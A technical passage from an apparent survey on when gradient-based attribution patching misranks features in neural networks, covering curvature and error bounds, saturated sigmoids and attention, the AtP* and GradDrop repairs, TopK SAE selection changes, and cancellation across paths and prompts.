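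Curvature may reorder features less when the model is confident. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for image classifiers with piecewise linear neurons, the Hessian approaches a rank-one matrix in the direction of the gradient g as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1 and the number of classes grows. If H = c·ggᵀ with c positive, then q = ½cs², so features with equal scores have equal second-order terms, and features with positive scores keep their order. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the first-order and second-order maps of important pixels were similar when the classifier was confident and could differ significantly when it wasn't.

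The theorem describes the Hessian as a whole, though, and assumes that the wrong classes share the leftover probability equally. The second-order term can still be large relative to the score when a feature changes the logit of one particular token. Suppose a wrong token has small probability ε and an ablation raises its logit by w. The score is εw and the second-order term is about ½εw². The omitted term is therefore about w/2 times the score, however confident the model is, and the two are about equal at w = 2.

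### Curvature from the layers before the softmax

Most features sit several layers before the logits, and the later layers add curvature of their own. The chain rule separates the two sources:

H = JᵀFJ + Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ

J contains the slopes of the logits with respect to the activation, F is the softmax matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, yₖ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and ∇²zₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit k. Mudarisov and colleagues prove this identity for a model's hidden states. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) uses it for changes to a model's weights.

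The softmax's contribution to the curvature is never negative, but the rest of the network's contribution can have either sign, so a first-order score can overestimate or underestimate a feature's effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an intervention can shift attention patterns, open or close gates, and change the statistics that normalisation layers use. Each of these makes the logits depend nonlinearly on the feature.

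With a single correct token, a low loss gives no reason to expect a better ranking, because the scores and both kinds of curvature shrink together as the loss falls. Mudarisov and colleagues show that the part of the curvature from earlier layers shrinks, and conclude that the softmax part dominates when the model predicts well. This doesn't follow, because the softmax part shrinks too: no entry of F can exceed 1 − p, where p is the correct token's probability. The scores shrink because they contain the factors pₖ − yₖ.

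Their measurements are more encouraging for first-order scores. They added random perturbations of various sizes to the hidden states of language models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the change in loss with three predictions: the first-order term, the softmax part of the second-order term, and the sum of the two. The first-order prediction did almost as well as the sum, and far better than the second-order term alone. But unlike a small random perturbation, an ablation moves the activation all the way along a direction chosen because the model uses it. The predictions also left out the curvature of the other layers.

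### The error bound and its assumption

Zhang and Wang look at ordinary patches instead. They measure effects on the log-probability of the correct token, which is the loss with its sign reversed, and split the remainder into two pieces:

r = q + Φ

Φ contains everything beyond second order. To limit it, they assume that the Hessian doesn't change too quickly along the path of the patch. After a fraction t of the change, it may differ from the original Hessian by at most L₃t‖δ‖, for some constant L₃. Taylor's theorem gives

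Φ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(x + tδ) − H(x)]δ dt

The assumption bounds the integrand by L₃‖δ‖³t(1 − t), and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so |Φ| is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Dividing this bound by |q| gives the constant α from the reliability score's error bound. If α is below 1, the relative error |r|/|s| lies between (1 − α)R and (1 + α)R.

In the softmax example, F has a reliability score R of 0.4 and a relative error of 0.48, while G has an R of 6.5 and a relative error of 9.4. G's high R correctly indicates that its attribution score is useless, though R is lower than the actual relative error.

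The bound requires a value for L₃, which is unknown for real networks. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of each patch, on 20 prompts per model. The resulting limit on Φ held for 82% of 2,877 head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% of 4,152 pairs in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The limit always holds with the true L₃, so the estimate was too low for the pairs where it failed. Three points along one direction can easily miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the estimated L₃ was at least 30 times its typical mid-network value.

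The bound is also loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual Φ in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma. Because it sometimes fails and is usually several times too large, it can't guarantee the order of two close scores.

The term q is also not always the larger part of the remainder. On the name-completion task in Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that adding q to the scores raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%.

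### Local curvature or downstream curvature?

Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes from the network's response to a patch, not from the nonlinearity of the patched component. Their evidence concerns neurons, each of which applies a curved activation function f to an input z. They compared the local curvature, |f″(z)|, with the network-level curvature, which is the size of the second derivative of the model's output with respect to z. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the scores with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

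This comparison leaves out a factor. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²L/dz² = L″(a)f′(z)² + L′(a)f″(z)

The activation function contributes L′(a)f″(z) to the second derivative of the loss, and the slope L′(a) varies between neurons and can be positive or negative. So f″(z) could be almost uncorrelated with the total second derivative even if the rest of the network were linear.

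In this example, two neurons use GeLU, a common activation function, and everything after them is linear. Both neurons start with input z = 0, where GeLU has slope 0.5 and second derivative 0.80. The loss has slope 1 with respect to the first neuron's output and −1.2 with respect to the second's. A patch raises the first neuron's input to 1 and lowers the second's to −1.

| Neuron | Score at the input | Score + ½f″δ² | Score + ½L′f″δ² | Effect |
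|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Local curvature alone puts the scores in the wrong order. Adding ½f″δ² raises both scores by 0.40, so their order stays wrong, but including the slope L′ corrects it.

The two published figures are also hard to reconcile. If f″ were at most half the true curvature, a correction based on it could increase a mostly second-order error by no more than about half, even with the wrong sign. It couldn't raise the typical error from 35% to 750%. A large overestimate of the curvature would better explain the 750%, and leaving out a slope well below 1 would produce one.

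### Errors by type of component

Scoring the same neuron before and after its activation function f tests more directly where the error comes from. Setting the neuron's input to its value from another prompt has exactly the same effect as setting its output to the corresponding value, so the two scores differ only because the score at the input approximates f with a straight line.

Zhang and Wang measured both, along with other components, on factual prompts in which they replaced one token with a random one. The residual stream in the table is the running vector that every layer adds its output to.

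| Component | Median relative error of the score | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 Small |
| Output of a whole MLP block | 46% | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Residual stream | 42–45% | Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Small |

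In Pythia-2.8B, the median error falls from 35% at the neurons' inputs to 6% at their outputs. Most of the error at the input therefore comes from the neuron's own activation function, contrary to the general claim that it comes from the rest of the network. That claim does hold for attention-head outputs and the residual stream, where there is no nonlinearity at the point of intervention, so all of the error must arise downstream. It is therefore better to rank neurons by scores computed after the activation function, which takes no extra computation.

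The large errors for the residual stream and whole MLP blocks fit Nanda's earlier observation that the approximation is decent for "small" activations, such as head outputs, and bad for "big" ones. Making a change ten times larger in the same direction multiplies s by 10 and q by 100, so a relative error of 4% would become 40%.

LayerNorm is probably not the main source of attribution patching's error, though it seemed a likely one. It divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which a small patch barely alters but a large one can change considerably. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced that standard deviation with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to compensate. The accuracy of attribution patching did not significantly improve. The replacement did eliminate the error of direct logit attribution,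 which had averaged 49% of the effect size for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct contribution to the logits while holding LayerNorm's scale fixed. A gradient already includes the first-order change in the scale, which may be why the replacement helped attribution patching less.

For SAE features, most of the error also seems to be second-order. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, and adding q cut the mean absolute error by more than 80% at both.

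These differences matter most for lists that mix component types. If 5% were a firm limit on the relative error, a ratio of 1.11 between two positive scores would guarantee their order. A limit of 35% would require a ratio of 2.08. The figures in the table are medians, so half of the errors are larger. A list that mixes attention heads with neurons scored at their inputs is therefore much less reliable than a list of heads alone.

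Curvature can also vary by layer. For the influential heads in Pythia-410M's name-completion task, reliability scores (higher means less reliable) are highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that perform the task. The candidates for the top ranks therefore have unusually uncertain attributions.

### Errors by output measure

Nanda recommends the logit difference partly because it is roughly linear in the final residual stream, which suggests that curvature should affect it less than it affects the loss. Zhang and Wang compared five output measures on 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, scoring the neurons before the activation function.

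| Output measure | Relative error of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token's logit | 33.3% | 27.9–38.7% |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | 33.1–44.7% |
| Log-probability, probability or cross-entropy loss | 40.9% | 35.0–46.8% |

For these neurons, the softmax seems to add little error. The logit difference doesn't pass through the softmax, yet its error is only two points below that of the loss, and the intervals overlap. Bypassing the softmax therefore may not be why the raw logit has the lowest error.

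Almost the only nonlinearities between a last-layer neuron and the raw logit are the neuron's own activation function and the final LayerNorm. A 33% error there is further evidence that local curvature is the main source of error when researchers score neurons at their inputs.

The agreement between the last three measures is less informative than it looks. Cross-entropy on one token is the negative log-probability, so those two must match. Probability matches them only because patching one of these neurons barely changes the probability. Reversals like the one between F and G need much larger logit changes, which are more likely when a patch replaces a whole head or layer.

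### The reliability score as a detector

The reliability score is useful if it can identify bad attribution scores before anyone measures the effects. Zhang and Wang tested this on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a relative error above 50% as bad. A randomly chosen bad case had a higher reliability score than a randomly chosen good one with probability 0.70 (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The rank correlation between the reliability score and the actual relative error was 0.48.

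With a cut-off of 0.3, R flagged 40% of all components. It caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of those it flagged were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of components were bad overall, compared with 3% of those left unflagged. R is therefore more reliable when it leaves a component unflagged than when it flags one. The share it flags also varies widely. In another test on the same model, the same cut-off flagged only 7%.

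R performs much better outside the smallest cases. When Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the length of the change, the AUC was above 0.97 in the upper three quarters for every model they evaluated, and sorting by the size of the true effect gave the same result. R is probably unstable in the lowest quarter because it divides by an attribution score that is often close to zero. Most of those components have little influence on a top-k list. A researcher can sort by the length of the change in advance, but sorting by the true effect requires the measurements that R is meant to replace.

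Even a perfect detector of this kind would detect errors in the size of the scores, which don't necessarily change their ranking. A large error that scales every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, and two close scores can swap places even when R is small for both.

R also discards the sign of q, which can change the order. Suppose two features have attribution scores of 0.5 and 0.4, both with R = 0.2. If both second-order terms are positive, the effects are about 0.60 and 0.48 and the order is right, but if the first is negative and the second positive, the effects are about 0.40 and 0.48 and the order is wrong. Computing R already produces the signed q, so a researcher can check the ranking by comparing s + q for the two features instead of relying on R alone.

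## Flat regions and thresholds, where the gradient misses the effect

A second-order correction helps when the slope at the original run is a reasonable starting point. But sometimes that slope is nearly zero, and the loss changes steeply only once the feature has moved further from its original value. The first-order score is then tiny even if the feature's effect is large, so one of the most important features can rank last.

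### Saturation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's counterexample uses the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If an ablation moves the sigmoid's input from 8 to 0, the output falls from 0.9997 to 0.5. The slope at 8 is 0.000335, so the gradient times the change in input gives a drop of 0.0027, which is about 186 times too small. If the input starts at 12, the estimate is about 6,800 times too small. Ranking by these estimates would put a feature with a linear effect of 0.01 above both, although its actual effect is about 50 times smaller.

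The second-order term barely helps. It adds 0.011 for the move from 8 to 0, bringing the estimate to 0.013. Each of the first seven terms of the Taylor series is larger than the one before, so an estimate that stops after two terms misses nearly all of the effect. The reliability score here is 4.0, which correctly marks the attribution score as useless but does not show how large the effect is.

The reverse move, from 0 to 8, produces an overestimate. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the score is 2.0, but the actual effect is 0.50. This error is much less harmful, because patching the top-ranked features will expose it.

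A plateau also doesn't harm the ranking if the change stays on it. Moving a sigmoid's input from 8 to 5 changes its output by only 0.006, so the feature's low score correctly ranks it near the bottom. Saturation also doesn't change the signed order of features that all add to the input of the same sigmoid, because the loss depends on them through one increasing function. The ranking fails when one feature acts through a saturated function and the feature it's compared with doesn't.

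A ReLU is a more extreme case because it outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is exactly zero. All features that act only through a switched-off ReLU therefore get an attribution of zero and tie in the ranking.

### Saturated attention

Language models contain many functions of this kind, because every attention head uses a softmax. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token so far. The softmax turns these dot products into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

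Suppose a patch changes the key of a single token. For any one query, only one dot product a changes, and the weight on that token is

w = eᵃ / (eᵃ + C) = σ(a − log C)

where C is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens and stays fixed. Kramár and colleagues point out that the softmax has become a sigmoid. Its slope is w(1 − w), which is close to zero when the head attends almost entirely to the token or almost entirely elsewhere. A weight of 0.9997 gives exactly the example above, and so does a weight of 0.0003 if the patch raises the dot product by 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general distance: a small weight w becomes large only after its dot product has risen by about log(1/w).

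Patching a query is more complicated, since all the dot products move at once. *Echo* (2026) derives the slope of the head's output with respect to the query as

VᵀSK / √d

The rows of K and V are the keys and values, d is the length of a key, and S is the softmax Jacobian diag(w) − wwᵀ, where w is the vector of attention weights. No entry of S can exceed 1 minus the largest attention weight. If that weight is 0.9997, the slope is close to zero whatever the keys and values are.

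The value vectors don't have this problem, because the head's output is linear in them when the attention weights are fixed. A ranking that mixes queries, keys, values and head outputs will therefore tend to place queries and keys too low.

Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open language model. They ran it on a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, and patched in activations from a prompt about Beijing. Many attention components, especially queries and keys, ranked far lower by score than by true effect. Patching many of these queries and keys changed some attention weight substantially, as the saturation explanation predicts.

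How much of an effect saturated attention can hide depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of replacing an entire activation vector, so most of that effect did not depend on them. When the experiments instead swapped activations along directions trained to influence the output, the effect outside the intended route ran largely through the attention weights of the token where the answer appears. SAE directions are trained to reconstruct activations, not to influence the output, so neither result shows how often saturated attention hides an SAE feature's effect.

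### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues repair the problem by running the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it. For a patched query or key, the repaired score is

s = (w′ − w)·∂L/∂w

where w′ is the list of attention weights after the patch, and ∂L/∂w holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the original weights. These slopes don't vanish just because the head is saturated, since they depend on the value vectors and the layers that follow.

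Computing w′ is simple for queries. The researcher takes the queries from the run on the other prompt, combines them with the original keys, and applies the softmax. This takes about as much compute as the attention step of one forward pass.

Keys take more work, because each one affects the attention weights of every later query. Recomputing all the weights for each of T keys takes on the order of T³ operations per head. The shortcut uses the fact that changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other. If the weight on the patched token goes from wₜ to wₜ′, its contribution to the score for one query is

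c(gₜ − b), with c = (wₜ′ − wₜ)/(1 − wₜ)

g is the list of slopes ∂L/∂w, and b is the average of those slopes under the original weights. The sigmoid gives wₜ′ directly, so the total falls to order T² operations. Applying the repair to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on three tokens, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A patch to the first token's key lowers its dot product with the query by 5. The ordinary score for this patch is 0.07. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives new weights of about 0.25, 0.38 and 0.38, and multiplying the changes in the weights by the gradient gives a repaired score of 0.51. This is the true effect if everything after the attention weights is linear.

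On the Barcelona prompt, this repair accounted for most of the improvement from the full method, AtP*, which also includes a change to handle effects that cancel. For rankings averaged over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the repair alone for attention components. For neurons, they recommend ordinary attribution patching, with each score taken after the activation function. Both methods compute the nearest nonlinearity exactly instead of approximating it with a gradient.

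The repair covers only the softmax that a query or key feeds directly. A neuron or SAE feature several layers earlier may influence the loss through many later heads, and its ordinary score still uses the slope of each head's softmax. Kramár and colleagues sketch an extension that scores connections instead of components. For a connection from an early component to a later neuron, it estimates the change in the neuron's input linearly, recomputes the neuron's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. However, the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components.

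### Output measures that are flat at the original run

Sometimes the output measure itself has a flat region, which affects every feature at once. The standard example is KL divergence, for which every score is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) lists this as a limitation. KL divergence was recommended for an earlier method of finding circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, but that method measured effects directly. The 2023 paper had to use task-specific measures instead.

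For the KL divergence, the second-order term is the first one that can rank anything. If an ablation changes the logits by u, the divergence is

KL = log E[eᵘ] − E[u] ≈ ½Var[u]

with the average and variance again weighted by the original probabilities. Features F and G from the softmax example have divergences of 0.10 and 0.94. The variance term gives 0.08 and 0.65, which is the right order.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* shows how much variation a list of zeros can hide. In GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task, the divergences for 100 ablated SAE features had a median of about 0.001 and a 90th percentile about 20 times higher. The sample included only the features with the largest attribution scores for the logit difference. It could therefore miss a feature that has a large divergence because it changes many other tokens' probabilities,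 but doesn't change the two names' logits.

The ordinary loss can have the same problem when it is computed on text the model wrote. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing attribution on completions sampled from the model. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over everything the model might write after a given prompt, is exactly zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Every feature's average signed score is therefore zero, while its average effect is the KL divergence. Their method avoids this problem because it sorts completions by behaviour and subtracts one group's scores from the other's.

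### Confident predictions and the oldest version of the score

On ordinary text, the loss is nearly flat wherever the model is confident. If there are two possible tokens and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9997, an ablation that makes them equally likely raises the loss by 0.69, but its first-order Taylor score is 0.0027. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probability can saturate, and recommend including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

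Researchers met this problem in the 1980s. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, a 1989 paper on shrinking networks, defined a unit's relevance as the rise in error when the unit is removed. To avoid a separate pass through the training data for every unit, they imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's output, with α = 1 for normal operation and α = 0 for removal. Their estimate of the relevance was

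−∂E/∂α at α = 1

By the chain rule, this equals minus the unit's activation times its gradient, which is exactly the first-order score for zero ablation. The score is nearly 30 years older than the papers that Kramár and colleagues credit.

Mozer and Smolensky tested it on a small network that had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule, and another learned the exception. They considered the rule unit clearly more relevant, because it accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Averaged over 100 trained networks, the scores were:

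| Error measure | Rule unit | Exception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference from the target | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Squared difference from the target | 0.029 | 0.033 |

The squared error reverses the order because its slope is proportional to the remaining error. The network learned the exception last, so its error on that input was still larger than on any of the other 15. For instance, 15 inputs with an error of 0.01 each contribute a total slope of 0.3, while one input with an error of 0.2 contributes 0.4. The absolute error has the same slope at any distance from the target, so it gives all 16 inputs equal weight. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but ranked units with the absolute error.

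Changing the error measure didn't make the scores accurate. In another test, one input was enough to solve the task. Removing it raised the error by 5.36, but its score was only 0.46. Saturated output units probably explain much of this gap. The input still ranked first by a wide margin because the other three inputs had almost no effect.

A language model's cross-entropy loss has the same weakness as the squared error. Its slope with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the slope is close to zero when p is near 1. Scores averaged over a text therefore depend mostly on the tokens the model predicts badly. A feature that keeps thousands of easy predictions right can rank below one that slightly affects a few hard ones.

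### Weights at a trained minimum

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss, and it stops making progress where the gradient with respect to every weight is zero. At such a point, the first-order score for deleting any weight is also zero, as it is for KL divergence.

In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, therefore ranked weights by the next term. Deleting a weight u changes it by −u, so its predicted effect is

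½hu²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A weight of 1 with h = 0.1 has a predicted effect of 0.05, and a weight of 0.2 with h = 4 has one of 0.08. The smaller weight matters more, although ranking by size would delete it first.

The formula assumes that training has converged, so the first-order term is zero, and that the error is nearly quadratic, so the higher terms are negligible. It also assumes that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects, which removes the need for the full Hessian. Le Cun and colleagues used a network for reading handwritten digits that had only 2,578 parameters, but its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. They could compute the diagonal entries alone with about as much computation as a gradient.

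The predicted total increase in error matched the actual increase until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted. Deleting the parameters with the smallest predicted effect first raised the error much less than deleting those with the smallest magnitude first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same scale. The paper did not compare the predicted and actual effects of individual weights, so its evidence for the ranking is indirect.

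Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replied that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights, and proposed a method that uses all the second derivatives. They criticized the assumption that the Hessian is diagonal, which matters when a researcher deletes several weights or adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. When a researcher ranks weights by the effect of deleting each one alone, the second-order term doesn't include the off-diagonal entries.

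Training to a minimum sets the average gradient of the weights to zero, but individual activations can still have nonzero gradients, so feature scores on a particular prompt don't vanish. Averaging scores over the training data can make them vanish, however. Multiplying a neuron's output by a gate is the same as multiplying all its outgoing weights by that gate. At an exact minimum, the average slope of the loss with respect to the gate must therefore be zero, and so must the neuron's average zero-ablation score over the training data. Real language models don't reach an exact minimum, and researchers usually choose prompts that show a specific behaviour. Still, signed scores averaged over a large sample of ordinary text could consist largely of small residuals from incomplete training.

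### SAEs that keep only the largest features

Some functions have jumps as well as flat regions. A TopK SAE, the type that Li studied, computes a raw value for every feature but uses only the k largest as strengths. Suppose k is 2 and three features have raw values of 5.00, 2.00 and 1.99. Their strengths are 5.00, 2.00 and 0. If an ablation in an earlier layer raises the third value by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second, and its strength jumps from 0 to 2.01.

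The gradient predicts no change in that strength, because the strength stays at zero for any small enough shift. All the higher derivatives are zero too, so the second-order term can't predict the jump. The reliability score becomes zero divided by zero, so it can't detect the jump either. Only the feature's margin can show the risk, and here it is just 0.01.

Such small margins are common. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs for the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, set one feature at a time to zero, and checked which features the SAE in the next layer selected. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. The SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token, so another feature is usually just below the cut-off. Reducing a feature's strength by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

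When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in strengths, depending on the pair. The strength of a typical feature among them changed 6 to 10 times as much as its raw value.

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive raw value, so a feature that crosses zero starts with a strength near zero instead of jumping. Zeroing a feature pushed at least one feature in the next layer across zero in 69% of cases, nearly as often as features crossed the threshold in the TopK pairs, but the crossing features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The first-order prediction of the strengths had an error of 0.075 for the ReLU pair and 0.74 to 0.80 for the TopK pairs, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

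JumpReLU SAEs, a third common type, keep a feature's raw value only if it exceeds that feature's threshold. They should have the same problem as TopK SAEs wherever the threshold is well above zero, although Li did not measure any JumpReLU SAEs.

Li's fix resembles the one for attention. It predicts to first order how much each feature's raw value shifts, including features that were not selected, and then applies the selection rule exactly. The predicted strengths are exact if the layer between the two SAEs is linear along the change. On the five TopK pairs, the error fell to between 0.03 and 0.13. Recomputing the attention weights exactly before applying the selection rule reduced it further.

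Selecting the features again is essential. In a comparison that pooled three intervention sizes on one Pythia-70M pair, tracking the unselected features but comparing them with the old cut-off left an error of 0.52, and selecting again reduced it to 0.03.

The method can be slower than rerunning the layer for each intervention, which gives exact answers. For 48 interventions at one token on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the method took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the layer took 2.9 milliseconds.

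### When selection changes affect a ranking

Selection changes can reorder features if the output measure is the strength of a feature in a later SAE. For example, a researcher might ask which earlier features switch on a feature for deception. An earlier feature that pushes the deception feature just over the cut-off can have a large effect but a score of zero. The same can happen when the output measure is the loss, if the researcher feeds an SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model in place of the original activation, because the path to the loss then passes through the SAE. Li measured errors in predicted strengths but did not rank the earlier features, so it isn't known how often their order changes.

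The jumps don't matter when the edit goes straight into the model's own later layers. The mean ablation in the OpenAI study worked this way, so no SAE selected features after the edit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* computes its attribution scores differently, adding the SAE's reconstruction to the activation and subtracting the same quantity as a constant. The two terms cancel in the forward pass, leaving the model unchanged, but the gradient still reaches the SAE's features.

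Even a later TopK SAE causes no problem if its reconstruction error ε is recomputed along with everything else. The reconstruction and ε then add up to the model's actual activation, so the change in ε cancels any jump in the reconstruction.

This explains why Li's better predictions of the strengths gave worse predictions of the model's output. When writing the strengths back into the model, Li kept ε at its original value, which removed the cancellation. The features that entered or left the selection typically added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation. Across 4,893 ablations on the subject–verb agreement task, the average error in the predicted logit difference was 0.285 with the new selection and 0.146 with the old one. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237, which equals the average size of the true effect, so even the old selection's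 average error was about 60% of the average effect.

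## Sums over paths and prompts, and the removal of several features

When a score has a single term, a 10% error can only reorder features whose scores are already close. The same error in each term matters more when the score is a sum of large terms with opposite signs, because the terms can nearly cancel while their errors do not. Every feature's score is a sum over the paths from the feature to the output, and most published rankings also average over prompts. Researchers who remove several features together often add the features' scores, which leaves out any interaction between them.

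### Paths that nearly cancel

A feature can affect the loss directly, through its own contribution to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add to the stream. A path from the feature to the output can pass through or skip each later layer, so ten later layers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The gradient is the sum of the slopes along all the paths.

Suppose ablating a feature raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the first-order estimate of the direct part is exact and the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too small, the score is 1.00 − 0.855 = 0.145. The 10% error on one path causes a 190% error in the total, and the feature wrongly ranks above another whose score and effect are both 0.10.

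An error in the other direction is worse. If the indirect estimate is 5% too large, the score is 0.0025, 20 times too small. A researcher who patches only the top-ranked features would probably never check this feature. If the estimate is 10% too large, the score is −0.045, which has the wrong sign.

Near-cancellation is plausible in language models because later components often compensate for the loss of an earlier one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) lists several known causes of this compensation. Backup attention heads take over from missing ones, some MLP neurons erase what earlier components wrote, and LayerNorm amplifies the remaining components when one is removed.

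A sum over paths can also be wrong even when the estimate for every path is right. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an input x = 3 feeds both a query, 4x, and a key, 5x, whose product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero in the query alone lowers the product by 180, and so does setting it to zero in the key alone. The first-order estimate adds these two drops to get 360, but setting x to zero in both lowers the product by only 180. A feature that acts through both sides of a product can therefore rank above a feature with nearly twice its effect.

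### GradDrop

In AtP*, Kramár and colleagues handle cancelling paths with a step called GradDrop. It recomputes every score once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes all paths through the layer. If the layer carried one side of a cancellation, the other side remains in the score. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the L scores, where L is the number of layers, and divides by L − 1. The divisor is L − 1 because a feature's direct path disappears when its own layer is dropped.

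Suppose the feature that scored 0.0025 is in a model with 36 layers, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping the feature's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.0025. These scores sum to 1.085, and dividing by 35 gives 0.031, which is much closer than 0.0025 to the true effect of 0.05. A feature with only a direct path and a score of 0.0025 keeps that score, so GradDrop separates the two.

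GradDrop has three drawbacks. It needs a backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation. It discards the sign of the effect, so it can rank features only by absolute effect. It also gives a fairly high score to a feature whose paths really cancel. If the direct and indirect effects were exactly 1.00 and −1.00, GradDrop would still give 0.029, an overestimate that patching would reveal.

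Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using the prompt about Barcelona. Their plot of true rank against estimated rank shows that it greatly improved the estimates for the most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. To check that cancellation had caused the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Three of the corrected neurons stood out, with ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, it must have occurred between indirect paths.

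In the AtP* paper's experiments, GradDrop reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because a feature whose paths cancel on one prompt often has a clearly nonzero score on others. The paper therefore recommends the full AtP* only for single pairs of prompts.

### Signed and absolute averages over prompts

Averaging over prompts can produce cancellation of its own. Here are the scores of three invented features on four prompts:

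| Feature | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.46 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Rare | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The signed mean ranks the features Rare, Steady, Mixed, while the mean of absolute values ranks them Mixed, Rare, Steady. If the scores are accurate, the first order is correct for the effect on average loss, and the second is correct for the average size of the effect on each prompt's loss. Ablating Mixed on all four prompts would barely change the average loss, but it would change each individual prediction more than ablating Steady would.

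The signed mean is more sensitive to errors in the scores. If every score could be off by 5%, Steady's mean could move by at most 0.005, but Mixed's could move by about 0.025, more than twice its value. Averaging over many prompts would partly cancel independent errors, but not errors that share a sign. The final softmax produces errors that share a sign, because its second-order term is never negative. If the remainder were 0.05 on every prompt, Mixed's mean effect would be 0.06, six times its mean score.

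Kramár and colleagues average absolute scores to avoid this problem, although their formal definition of a component's contribution takes the absolute value after averaging. Mixed contributes 0.01 by that definition, but its mean absolute score is 0.49. They can tolerate the resulting overestimates because they patch the top-ranked components afterwards. They found that true effects often cancel across prompts in the name-completion task, but did not measure how much this changes the ranking. Zhang and Wang also rank attention heads by the mean absolute score.

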